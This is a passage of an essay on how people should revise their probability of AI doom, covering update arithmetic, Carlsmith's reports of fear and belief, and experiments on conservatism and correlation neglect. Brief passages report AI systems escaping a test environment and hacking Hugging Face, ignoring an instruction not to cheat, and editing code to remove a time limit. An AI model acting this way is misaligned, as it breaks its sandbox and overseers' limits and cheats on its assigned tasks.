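Someone with a k of 0.5 who has just moved from 10% to 14% has closed half the gap, so 4 points remain and the warranted credence is 18%. If they make no deliberate correction, they will move to 16%, then 17%, then 17.5%. They could go straight to 18% now, but nothing in the model justifies going to 100%, or even to 25%.

Other values of k give quite different answers for the same move from 10% to 14%:

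| Fraction covered each time (k) | Remaining gap | Warranted credence | Next revision if the person stays sluggish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 point | 15% | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 18% | 2 points |
| 0.25 | 12 points | 26% | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 36 points | 50% | 3.6 points |

For the evidence to warrant certainty of doom, k would have to be about 0.044, meaning the person moves less than a twentieth of the way to certainty at each revision. At that rate, getting close to certainty could take decades of annual revisions.

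In every row of the table, the next revision is smaller than the last because the gap shrinks each time. A person whose steps stay the same size or grow must be doing something besides slowly closing a fixed gap. For example, someone who goes from 2% to 4% to 7% to 11% has taken steps of 2, 3 and 4 points. They may keep receiving new evidence, as the person waiting for an alignment solution does with each month that passes without one. Otherwise they have some other fault, and using the formula to jump ahead won't fix it.

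One such fault is a wrong model of the subject. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects forecasts that repeatedly missed in the same direction. The UN kept predicting that falling birth rates in certain countries would level off, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters kept wrongly expecting solar power's growth to plateau after each year's surge. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to a measure of AI capabilities from the evaluation group METR, and the next AI model released scored above the curve.

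Those energy forecasters could have moved all the way to the latest data every year and still been wrong the next year, because they assumed that growth was about to stop. They needed a better model of solar power. Extrapolating its growth would have helped, but that is different from extrapolating one's own revisions. A quantity such as installed solar capacity can keep growing for a long time, whereas a credence can't go past 100%, and its past revisions need not continue at all.

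Economists apply the same formula to averages of many people's forecasts. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) shows that an average can be slow to change even when no forecaster is reasoning badly. Suppose a worrying paper on AI would raise any reader's estimate from 10% to 18%, and half of a group have read it. The group's average is 14%, and it will rise to 18% as the rest read the paper. But those who have already read it are at 18% and should stay there. If they raised their estimates because the average was rising, they would end up too high.

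Coibion and Gorodnichenko also show that concern for reputation can produce the same pattern. A forecaster who fears looking erratic may know that 18% is right and still announce 14%, because they said 10% last time. They doubted that reputation explained their own data, partly because academics, who publish their forecasts, revised less sluggishly than commercial banks did. Reputation may matter more for people who publish a p(doom) and have to defend it. Someone who shades their public number this way doesn't need a formula, because they already know their real credence.

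### Why five or six revisions cannot settle k

The formula is useful only to someone who knows their k, which can't be worked out from a short record of estimates. Suppose a person's estimates over several years were 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 13% and 14%. This record fits someone with a k of 0.25 who received one piece of evidence at the start that warranted 17%, and who still has 3 points to go. It fits equally well someone with a k of 1 who received five pieces of bad news, each a little weaker than the one before, and who has nothing left to correct. Each revision gives one equation, r = k(w − previous credence), but also adds an unknown, because fresh evidence may have changed w. Five revisions therefore give five equations in six unknowns, so k can be almost anything.

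To get further, the person has to assume something about the evidence, for instance that it is as likely to be good as bad and that one piece doesn't predict the next. Then each revision should equal (1 − k) times the one before plus the effect of new evidence, and they can estimate k from how strongly successive revisions correlate. Six revisions give only five pairs to compare. If the true k is 0.5, a standard approximation puts the margin of error at about 0.76 either way, which covers every possible value from 0 to 1. Narrowing it to 0.1 would take nearly 300 revisions, or about 24 years of revising p(doom) every month, and the person would have to stay equally sluggish throughout.

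Even decades of professional forecasts leave k uncertain. From US inflation forecasts between 1969 and 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated (1 − k)/k at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. That implies a k of about 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.80. For our person who moved from 10% to 14%, the warranted credence would be anywhere from 15% to 23%. These figures also describe an average across forecasters, so no individual can assume they apply in their own case.

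The estimate also assumes that forecasters keep using the same methods, which Frydman identifies in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors* as an assumption behind the whole approach. According to the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), the economist Stillwagon found that the conclusions from the same survey reverse if one allows for sudden changes in the relationship. People thinking about AI have probably changed their methods more than inflation forecasters have. For example, the commenter with the trip wires began by trusting Metaculus and AI researchers and only later formed their own view.

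Lewis suggests testing for sluggishness by checking forecasts against outcomes. If events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, for both first guesses and later revisions, the forecaster isn't underconfident. If their first forecasts pass this test but their later ones become more and more underconfident, they are probably updating too slowly. Both checks need many questions with known answers. A person's p(doom) is a forecast on a single question that may stay open for decades, so the best they can do is test themselves on other questions and hope they are no more sluggish about doom.

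### When the remedy is to go back

A person can also produce a run by updating too much. In the top comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a reader agrees that a steady trend probably indicates imperfect reasoning when neither the passage of time nor new evidence explains it. But the error could be double counting, in which case the person should undo some of their updates. The reader imagines hearing people announce, one after another, that they now believe some technical claim. You can't assess the evidence yourself, and you don't know whether they all relied on the same piece of it. You should update a little on each announcement, but you can easily end up updating too much overall.

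Suppose five colleagues have read the same paper and become convinced that AI is dangerous. Reading it yourself would double your odds, taking you from 10% to 18%. You haven't read it, and you treat each colleague's announcement as separate evidence that multiplies your odds by 1.5. Together, the five announcements multiply your odds by about 7.6, which takes you to 46%. The table compares this with the sluggish person who has a k of 0.5. The evidence warrants 18% in both cases.

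| Revisions made | Sluggish person | Person who overcounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 17% | 27% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 36% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 46% |

After one revision, the sluggish person and the overcounter are indistinguishable. By the fifth, the sluggish person has almost finished updating, while the overcounter should go back 28 points. The overcounter's revisions are more striking because they are bigger and show no sign of slowing, so onlookers are more likely to tell the overcounter to update all the way. An overcounter who follows this advice will make a large error much larger. Psychologists have tested how well people allow for evidence that reaches them through several sources.

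For people who really are sluggish, the corresponding risk is overcorrection. Someone with a k of 0.5 who thinks it is 0.25 will jump from 14% to 26% when they should move to 18%, so they go from 4 points too low to 8 points too high. They can't rely on later evidence to reveal the error, because if they have really stopped being sluggish, that evidence will move them by about the right amount from the wrong starting point.

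Someone who can't tell which fault they have can average over the possibilities. Suppose a person's latest revision in a run was from 10% to 14%. They think there is a 46% chance that they are sluggish with a k of 0.5 and should go up 4 points, a 20% chance that they overcounted and should go back 4 points, and a 34% chance that they updated correctly. On average they should go up by 0.46 × 4 − 0.20 × 4, or about 1 point, to 15%. These percentages are invented, and a person with good reason to think they are very sluggish would move further. But when the diagnosis is this uncertain, a run justifies only a small correction. The person would probably gain more by asking what caused each revision, since finding that four of the five came from the same paper would greatly change the 20% chance of having overcounted.

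### How much a coherent credence should move

The size and number of revisions matter as well as their direction. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* calculates how many small revisions a coherent person should expect to make. Suppose a p(doom) starts at 50% and moves up or down 1 percentage point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. This takes 2,500 moves on average. If all the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the person should make four or five such moves a week.

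In a reply, Lawrence Chan gave the general rule behind the figure. For a coherent credence, the variance of the total change equals the sum of the variances of the steps. Someone who starts at 50% and learns the truth will move by 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5², or 0.25. Each 1-point step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so 2,500 of them make up the total. Starting from 20%, the number is 1,600 steps, and with 10-point steps from 50%, it is only 25.

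Coherent revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up in this way and many of the revisions cancel out. In Kwa's model, a credence will typically be about 5 points from where it started after 25 moves of 1 point. Someone whose 25 moves were all upward has moved 25 points. If Kwa's model fits the evidence on AI, that person is almost certainly updating incorrectly, though they would still have to work out whether they were sluggish or overcounting.

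Chan objected that other models of the evidence give very different answers. Suppose someone puts doom at 50%, spreads that chance evenly over the next ten years, and expects no other evidence in the meantime. Each week without doom lowers their credence by about 0.1 percentage points. Their credence moves by more than 1 point only in the week doom arrives, if it does, so the expected number of such weeks is 0.5. This person could record hundreds of small falls in a row and still be coherent. Chan also pointed out that the average number of moves can mislead. Starting from 1%, the credence in Kwa's model moves 99 times on average, but half the time the first move takes it to zero, where it stays.

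The same arithmetic can also show when people revise their estimates too much. One commenter reported that their p(doom) often shifted by 5 points within one to three weeks. Someone starting at 50% should expect about 100 shifts of that size over ten years, or ten a year, so the commenter concluded that they were updating too often. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated a limit on swinging back and forth. Someone at 20% can give themselves at most a two-thirds chance of reaching 30%, and someone at 30% can give themselves at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of ten complete swings is therefore below half a percent. If someone alternates weekly between hope and gloom about AI and expects this to continue, their estimates probably reflect their moods.

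In a later statement, Kwa and Chan agreed that some models imply a 1-point move in most weeks and others don't, but that Chan's model, in which no evidence arrives until doom or the deadline, almost never describes a sufficiently capable reasoner. They still disagreed somewhat about ordinary people. Kwa thought people could reasonably make many small updates about AI, while Chan was unsure that most people should. Neither recommended aiming for a 1-point update every week. They thought people forecast better when they think about the problem itself than when they count their updates.

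## First-person reports of the gut and the stated number disagreeing

Carlsmith's own p(doom) more than doubled within about a year, and he thinks the original number was too low because it didn't match the fear he expected to feel later. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached that number by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier claims are true. He put 65% on its becoming possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or persuasion. He put 80% on there being strong incentives to build them, and 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive. His last three figures were 65% for some of these systems seeking power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage, 40% for this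 ending in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and 95% for that being an existential catastrophe. So the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith called his estimate of the risk from AI "highly-unstable". It implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion arrive. He later noticed that he was therefore predicting that, when he met such machines, he would on average be 92% confident that things would be all right. When he imagined meeting them, he expected to be much more frightened than that. By May 2022 his overall estimate was above 10%, which implies a risk of more than 15% if the machines arrive, assuming he still gave their arrival a 65% chance.

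A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted for feedback, had already raised a similar complaint. The commenter pointed out that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this was far too confident. The commenter hadn't seen any new AI system, and had only restated the estimate this way and asked whether it still sounded right.

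Carlsmith isn't sure how much of his revision was a response to evidence. He thinks he may have learned enough since 2021 to justify it, but also that he may simply have been wrong then. He recorded the higher figure six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbots that later startled him can't have caused the revision.

### Jolts from things he expected

Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013. He came to take the arguments seriously but couldn't picture the danger. When he asked a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine AI killing people, the colleague said "whirling knives". For years he treated his lack of fear as a sign that his explicit views might be too alarmist, and he tried to reconcile the two.

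As his first evidence against this policy, he describes his own reaction to the new chatbots. He had expected language models to improve quickly and knew of no reason for the trend to stop. But when he first used one of the latest models, he felt as though a fire alarm had gone off. He also realised that he had never imagined talking to an intelligent machine, although he had used Siri. When he first spoke aloud to a cleverer system and it answered in a human-sounding voice, he felt he had learned something.

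The second episode is about whether we live in a computer simulation. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated village like the one in The Sims. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the agents spread invitations and asked each other out on dates. When Carlsmith looked at a picture of the village, he felt more inclined to think he was in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it.

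Around the same time, he had a nightmare about the launch of a new AI system. The system instantly wrote everyone in the room a personal message that showed knowledge no familiar intelligence could have had. He read his and thought, "it's just like they said". By "they" he presumably meant the people who worry about AI, though he was one of them himself.

Carlsmith uses the phrase "noticing your non-confusion", which he credits to Trevor Levin, for what these episodes have in common. It plays on advice popular on LessWrong to notice when you are confused, because surprise suggests that something in your picture of the world is wrong. In these episodes, Carlsmith's picture was fine, but he still felt surprised by things he would have predicted if asked, and in one case had discussed. He concludes that people in such cases probably had information that their feelings didn't reflect.

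But a jolt like this can happen without any change in credence. Someone may be certain for weeks that their grandmother is dying and still be shaken by the call saying she has died. They had no probability to correct, and grieving in advance wouldn't have improved their reasoning. Similarly, a person can put AI doom at 20% and feel nothing, then feel dread after meeting an impressive chatbot and still put it at 20%, without violating conservation of expected evidence. Carlsmith writes that he felt more worried during the months before his essay, but he doesn't say that his probability rose again, so these episodes don't show that his credences were incoherent at the time.

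If someone's stated number does rise along with the feeling, we can check whether it rose too much. Suppose Carlsmith had been 95% sure that he would one day see something like the simulated village. Seeing it could then multiply his credence in any hypothesis by at most 1/0.95, for example from 20% to about 21%. Only some detail of the village that he hadn't expected could justify a bigger rise.

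The jolt also matters for people who base their stated number on their feelings. Carlsmith suspects many people do this, and at least one other person has described doing it.

### Other reports, and who writes them

In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee of an AI safety organisation describes their reaction in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. They had previously given a p(doom) of 5 to 15%, but say this figure came from "vibes" and that they hadn't really believed in the more extreme scenarios. They had scoffed at the idea that an AI might try to escape during a test. After the incident, they came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds. They think the vividness of the incident removed something that had been protecting them emotionally.

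This report fits the idea that a low number can come from a lack of feeling, but the writer also learned some facts. They describe a model finding excuses to ignore an explicit instruction not to cheat, and they concluded that OpenAI understood its own systems less well than they had assumed. They also began to take much shorter timelines seriously. An ordinary Bayesian could become more worried for these reasons without any emotional jolt, and since the writer gives no new p(doom), nobody can separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the feeling. Other people who followed the same incident felt very little because they already knew that models cheat on tests and can hack computers.

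In *Letter To Hacim*, Pomeranz describes thinking that the chance of AI doom was about 5%, perhaps higher, and that people should work hard on the problem. But Pomeranz felt no worry, having emotionally rounded the 5% down to zero because "5% things never happen".

Feelings can also catch up with beliefs without any news about AI. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to Carlsmith, describes a period about six months earlier when its writer grasped emotionally that they would die one day, probably before they wanted to. During the same period, their feelings about AI came into line with their stated beliefs, and they became more frightened of AI without learning anything new about it. The post uses this to illustrate both the costs and the benefits of such a change.

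Reports like these can't show how common the gap is, because there are only a few of them and people are much more likely to write an essay about a sudden change of heart than about feeling the same as last year. Someone who tried a new chatbot, felt a jolt and decided a week later that it meant nothing would also have less reason to publish. The people who do write tend to have taken AI risk seriously already. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, when he wrote his essay, and has since moved to the AI company Anthropic.

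The reports are also retrospective. Carlsmith says he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like the simulated village, but he worked this out after seeing it, and people often overestimate how well they would have predicted something they now know. The two figures he published in 2021 are the best-documented part of his account, because they don't depend on his memory.

### Whether the up-close self knows more

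Carlsmith used to treat a lack of fear as evidence against a danger. He now gives it less weight, partly because of cases where everyone would agree it means little. Young men have gone to war knowing they would probably see friends die and have still been unprepared for it. Most people know they will die but only feel it when a doctor shows them a scan, and nobody takes their earlier calm as evidence that they won't die. Katja Grace makes the same point about AI when she says that the Second World War was also abstract in 1935.

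The fear people feel close up isn't necessarily better evidence. Carlsmith trusts his later self partly because it will have seen more, but also because he thinks some things have to be realised as well as believed. He writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means.

That comparison supports less than Carlsmith needs. The soldier knows better than the journalist how bad a casualty is but may have a worse idea of how many there were, and p(doom) is a probability. Meeting a powerful AI could make its dangers feel much worse without making them any more probable. Carlsmith can reply that people who haven't grasped what "superintelligence" means will misjudge what such a system could do, and therefore how likely doom is. This seems right for someone whose number is low because they picture a slightly better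 Siri, but it is less convincing for someone who has thought through what the system could do and has doubts for other reasons.

The nervous passenger in Carlsmith's example of the flying phobia learns nothing about the safety of aircraft by boarding, so the accident statistics they knew at home are still their best evidence. This suggests that a person who expects to be frightened by a future AI should ask what they will know then that they don't know now. Learning that the system can deceive its testers would be evidence, but merely having the system in front of them would not.

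*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews evidence that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it, as they do on the plane. In some of the experiments, people waited through a countdown that might end in an electric shock, and they knew the probability. Their bodies reacted more strongly if the shock was going to be more painful, but its probability made little difference as long as the shock was possible.

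If fear of AI works the same way, it will be about as strong at a 5% chance of doom as at a 50% chance. A person may go almost directly from feeling nothing to feeling fully alarmed once the danger seems possible. The change shows that they have started taking the danger seriously, but not what probability they should assign to it.

Loewenstein and colleagues also describe fear growing just because an event is getting closer. In one study, students were offered a small payment to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. When the day came, most of the few who had agreed backed out, while those who had refused still refused. They had learned nothing new about the joke or the audience. A person whose worry about AI grows as the systems get nearer may be reacting the same way.

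### When the predicted fear never comes

Carlsmith also describes the opposite experience, in which people hardly react when AI does something they expected to find frightening. Sometimes the achievement turns out to be weaker evidence of danger than they had thought. But he suspects that people also imagine a frightening future as less ordinary than it will be. When AI can plan or pass a coding interview, they still live in the same flat and have the same back pain, so it doesn't feel like what they had feared.

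Scott Alexander's 2024 post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* gives two examples. An "AI scientist" built by the company Sakana edited its own code to remove a time limit. OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to hack into a protected file during a test. The testers had made the file inaccessible by mistake, so o1 got into a badly configured part of their computer to reach it. Alexander writes that in 2010 people would have named this sort of behaviour as a sign that AI had become dangerous. By 2024 each case had a boring explanation. Sakana's system was built to fix errors and treated running out of time as one, and o1 had instructions to hack. Alexander expects this to continue, to the point that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

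He can't say that this reaction is wrong. People once thought that a machine would need real intelligence to beat the world chess champion, but in 1997 Deep Blue did it by searching through enormous numbers of moves. They were right to conclude that chess was a poor test of intelligence. But people can explain away every milestone this way, including ones that should have worried them. Conditional forecasts help here too if people record their reasons, because anyone who later changes their mind about a milestone then has to answer those reasons.

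Habituation matters for Carlsmith's revision because the revision rested on a prediction about his own feelings, and people are often bad at predicting how they will feel. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of future events. In one of their studies, students in relationships predicted that two months after a break-up their happiness would be about 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Students who had been through a break-up reported about 5.4, roughly the same as those whose relationships had lasted. *Time heals all wounds?* describes people similarly overestimating their emotional reactions to exam grades, pregnancy tests and the results of a diet.

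*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main reasons why people overestimate their emotional reactions: they focus on the central event and forget what else will be going on, and they underestimate their ability to adapt. Carlsmith's picture of himself facing billions of superhuman machines could involve both errors, since it leaves out everyday concerns such as back pain. But his jolts from the chatbots and the village were stronger than he had expected, probably because he had imagined so little beforehand. People may well overestimate their reactions to events they picture vividly and underestimate their reactions to events they have never pictured.

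The size of the impact bias is also disputed. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* notes that recent work has found problems with the methods of some of the studies. *Using emotion to guide decisions* cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict the strength of their feelings about a particular event more accurately than how they will feel in general. So "how frightened will I be of that system?" is a better question than "how frightened will I be that year?" Even a perfect answer would only predict a feeling, since these studies measured emotions such as happiness and distress, not probabilities.

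### Different days, different numbers

Carlsmith says his concern also changes from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, while on others the argument for AI risk seems oddly specific, because it depends on AI systems having long-term goals, deceiving people patiently and then all rising up together. He notes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has reported similar swings.

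Swings this frequent are hard to explain as responses to evidence. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind at different times. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability of doom, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns six independent facts. Three each triple the odds and three each divide them by three, so they cancel out and the right answer is still 20%. But the person can think about only two of the facts at a time, selected at random.

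| Facts in mind | Share of days | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Two worrying | 20% | 69% |
| One of each | 60% | 20% |
| Two reassuring | 20% | 3% |

This person's number swings between 3% and 69% even though they learn nothing new. Carlsmith wonders in a footnote whether the average of such estimates would still have to obey the usual Bayesian limits. In this example the average over many days is 26%, which is 6 points too high. Averaging therefore doesn't fully correct the problem, but writing down all six facts and considering them together would.

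Grace's suggestion could also explain the jolts. A new model may keep the two most worrying facts in a person's mind for a week. Their estimate would go from 20% to 69%, and they would feel that they had finally understood the danger, when they had only stopped thinking about the other four facts. If so, the up-close self may have no more of the evidence in mind than the distant one.

Yudkowsky doubts that people should force these intuitions into a single number. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* he says that doing so "may do violence to your own mind", and that people who give the same number may have wildly different expectations. He would rather ask them what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. We would learn more about someone's reasoning from their answer, but not whether their concern is too high or too low, and a person who refuses to give any number can't check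 whether their estimate moves predictably.

### Dangers read about and dangers lived with

People also treat a rare event differently depending on whether they read its probability or learn it from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave students choices such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. One group read the odds. The other group saw two buttons on a screen and could press them to see sample outcomes as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds, but only 28% of those who tried the buttons.

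Part of the explanation is that the students didn't try the buttons for long. They typically pressed about 15 times in total, so perhaps seven times on the risky button, and seven presses have a 48% chance of never producing a 10% event. Critics suggested that this accounted for the whole difference. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argued that it didn't, and that people give experienced rare events too little weight even when their samples are accurate. *Experience and rationality under risk*, a 2020 study in which people saw every outcome in the right proportions, found a smaller effect. These people still exaggerated rare events, but less than people who had read the odds.

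Experience probably makes rare dangers feel smaller, though psychologists disagree about how much of this is just bad luck in sampling. Someone who has used AI every day for three years without harm has seen many safe outcomes, but they are very weak evidence about doom by 2070, because they would have been almost as likely whether the true risk was 1% or 50%. Most of the danger is supposed to come from systems that nobody has used yet, and people can't learn about extinction from repeated experience. Incidents such as the Hugging Face hack are more informative, but people who learn from experience also tend to give recent events too much weight, so they may be too afraid for a while after an incident.

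Organisations can learn the wrong lesson in the same way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Rehberger borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that organisations which ignore safety rules without consequences come to treat doing so as normal. People have partly blamed this habit for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Shuttles had flown 24 missions before then without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a 2% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 62%, so the record was only weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

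## Experiments on how people weigh evidence

Both advance updating and trend extrapolation assume that people adjust their beliefs too little in response to evidence. That assumption is hard to check for AI risk, because nobody knows exactly what credence the evidence supports. Psychologists and economists have instead tested people on problems where Bayes' theorem gives the right answer. People adjust too little on some of these problems and too much on others.

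### Bookbags and poker chips

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and others ran experiments with bags of coloured poker chips. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, describe a typical one. Participants learn that the chips in bag A are 60% red and 40% blue, and those in bag B are 40% red and 60% blue. The experimenter picks a bag, supposedly at random, and draws chips from it one at a time. Participants keep revising their estimate of the chance that it is bag A.

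A red chip should multiply the odds on bag A by 1.5, and a blue chip should divide them by 1.5. Suppose twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue. The blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four multiply the odds by about 5, so a person who started at 50% should be at 84%. Participants usually changed their estimates in the right direction, but by much too little. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. At that rate, they would end up between 58% and 69%.

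Edwards called this sluggish updating "conservatism". Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that it was equally strong regardless of people's starting probability or how many chips they had seen, but weaker when each chip was less informative.

Psychologists never settled what caused conservatism. People may misjudge what a single chip shows, or judge each chip correctly but fail to combine them. They may also cling to their first opinion or avoid giving probabilities near 0 or 1. Lopes got more accurate answers by having people say first which bag a chip favoured and then how strongly.

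Corner and colleagues suggest that some of the caution was reasonable. In many of these experiments the draws weren't random, because the experimenter felt for a chip of the colour they wanted. If a participant suspects that half the draws are fixed regardless of the bag's contents, a red chip should move them from 50% to only 55%, instead of 60%. Someone who discounts an AI company's announcements because they suspect hype may seem slow to change their mind for the same reason.

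### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In a 2019 survey of this research, the economist Daniel Benjamin concluded that people underreact to evidence far more often than they overreact. But the experiments he covered had hardly tested weak evidence. When participants saw a single draw from one of two bags with opposite proportions of two colors, the draw was always at least as informative as a chip from a bag with a 60:40 split.

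Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested much weaker evidence on 500 people online. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed participants the suit of one card from it. If 60% of the green deck's cards were spades and 60% of the purple deck's were diamonds, a spade made the green deck 60% likely. The majority suit's share varied from about 50.5% to 95%, and the decks had awkward numbers of cards, such as 337, to make the arithmetic harder.

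The error changed sign at 64%, where a card multiplies the odds by about 1.8. People moved too far when the card was weaker than this and not far enough when it was stronger. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the number by which a card should multiply the odds, people on average behaved as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. This formula gives the following answers for a person who starts at 50%:

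| Correct credence after one card | Credence the formula predicts |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 88% |

Augenblick and colleagues think people can tell which conclusion a card supports but only roughly how strongly, so they treat the evidence as closer to medium strength than it is. This explanation fits the finding that errors were larger among people who had less practice at the task or did worse on a test of careful thinking.

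The pattern also appeared when the two decks weren't equally likely at the start, and the error changed sign at 68%. In a more natural experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. A shot late in the game is much stronger evidence of who will win than an early one. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

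Outside the laboratory, Augenblick and colleagues studied over 5 million transactions on a sports prediction market and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. They didn't know the correct probabilities, so they used a version of the variance rule that Chan applied to p(doom). The uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). For a coherent person, the squared changes in credence should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. Prices moved more than this early in games and months before options expired, but tended to move less than this towards the end. This test is less direct than the experiments, because it uses the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news, and because prices depend on traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

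If people respond to AI news as they do to playing cards, someone who follows it every week may overreact to minor items and underreact to a decisive one. Suppose a person starts with a p(doom) of 10% and over a year reads ten more worrying items than reassuring ones. Each item should multiply or divide their odds by about 1.1, like a card from a deck with a 52.5% majority. Then researchers prove that a widely used model has been hiding its goals, which we assume should multiply the odds by 19.

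| | Warranted p(doom) | p(doom) with the card players' errors |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After a year of weekly news | 23% | 34% |
| After the decisive result | 85% | 79% |

By the end of the year, this person's estimate is 11 points too high, so advice to follow their trend would make it worse. After the decisive result, their estimate is 6 points too low, and the gap would be larger if the earlier error didn't partly offset the later one. If they had started from the correct 23%, they would have reached only 69%.

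A person who read the year's items all at once would probably make different errors. Participants reacted less to three cards shown together than to a single card as strong as the three combined, so people who read a monthly digest may overreact less than people who check the news every day.

In Carlsmith's example, a coherent person who puts the risk at 42% should go to 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart and to 10% if it isn't. A scary-smart GPT-6 is fairly weak evidence, since this person already expected it, and the formula predicts that they would overshoot slightly, to 51%. A disappointing GPT-6 would be much stronger evidence, but the formula predicts that they would fall only to about 15%, so their larger error would be staying too worried after good news.

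People may also look for the wrong evidence. In the working-paper version of the study, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before guessing, each costing more than the last. People bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. Someone who reads every AI headline but never reads a long technical evaluation may be making the same mistake.

### Several reports of the same evidence

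A person can count the same evidence twice by updating before it arrives and again afterwards. They can also do so by hearing it from several people and treating the reports as independent when they partly share a source, a mistake called correlation neglect.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people account for overlap between their sources. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly and heard about the others through three intermediaries, each of whom reported the average of A's estimate and one of the others. Instructions and a diagram explained this to everyone. A control group received the same information without the overlap.

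In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. Participants saw 12 from computer A and 10.5, 11 and 6 from the intermediaries. They could recover the second computer's 9 by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and could recover the other two estimates the same way. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen got about 9.9, because this gave 12 five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

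Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0 for the correct average to 1 for ignoring the overlap completely. Over ten rounds, the median person scored 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the control group. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference. When the researchers sorted the 94 people who saw overlapping reports into two types, about 17% were close to correct and 83% ignored most of the overlap. Using three types fitted the answers somewhat better, but most people still largely ignored the overlap.

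The participants could handle the arithmetic but mostly failed to notice that the overlap mattered. When the intermediaries passed on independent numbers multiplied by 1.5, almost everyone corrected for it. The median score fell to 0.09 with a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did, and to zero with instructions to work out the computers' average. It was also zero in a simpler version of the task.

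Trading didn't remove the error. In groups of four buyers and four sellers who traded assets worth the true number, prices were too high when computer A's number was high and too low when it was low, even though traders learned the true value after every round. In the 2013 version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann also found correlation neglect in a more familiar setting, when people forecast German economic growth from newspaper articles reporting two related forecasts.

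We can use the median score to estimate how far someone might overshoot after hearing from the five worried colleagues who had all read the same paper. The paper warranted a move from 10% to 18%, which is about a doubling of the odds. Someone who counts each colleague's worry as strongly as the paper itself doubles their odds five times and reaches 78%. Someone who neglects the overlap as much as the median participant did counts each colleague after the first as 0.68 of a new signal, and goes from 10% to 18%, 26%, 36%, 48% and finally 59%.

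Two more steps in this run, each the same size as the last, would take the person above 80%, when they should go back to 18%. If you ask each colleague what changed their mind, you may avoid the error entirely, as most participants did when given the hint.

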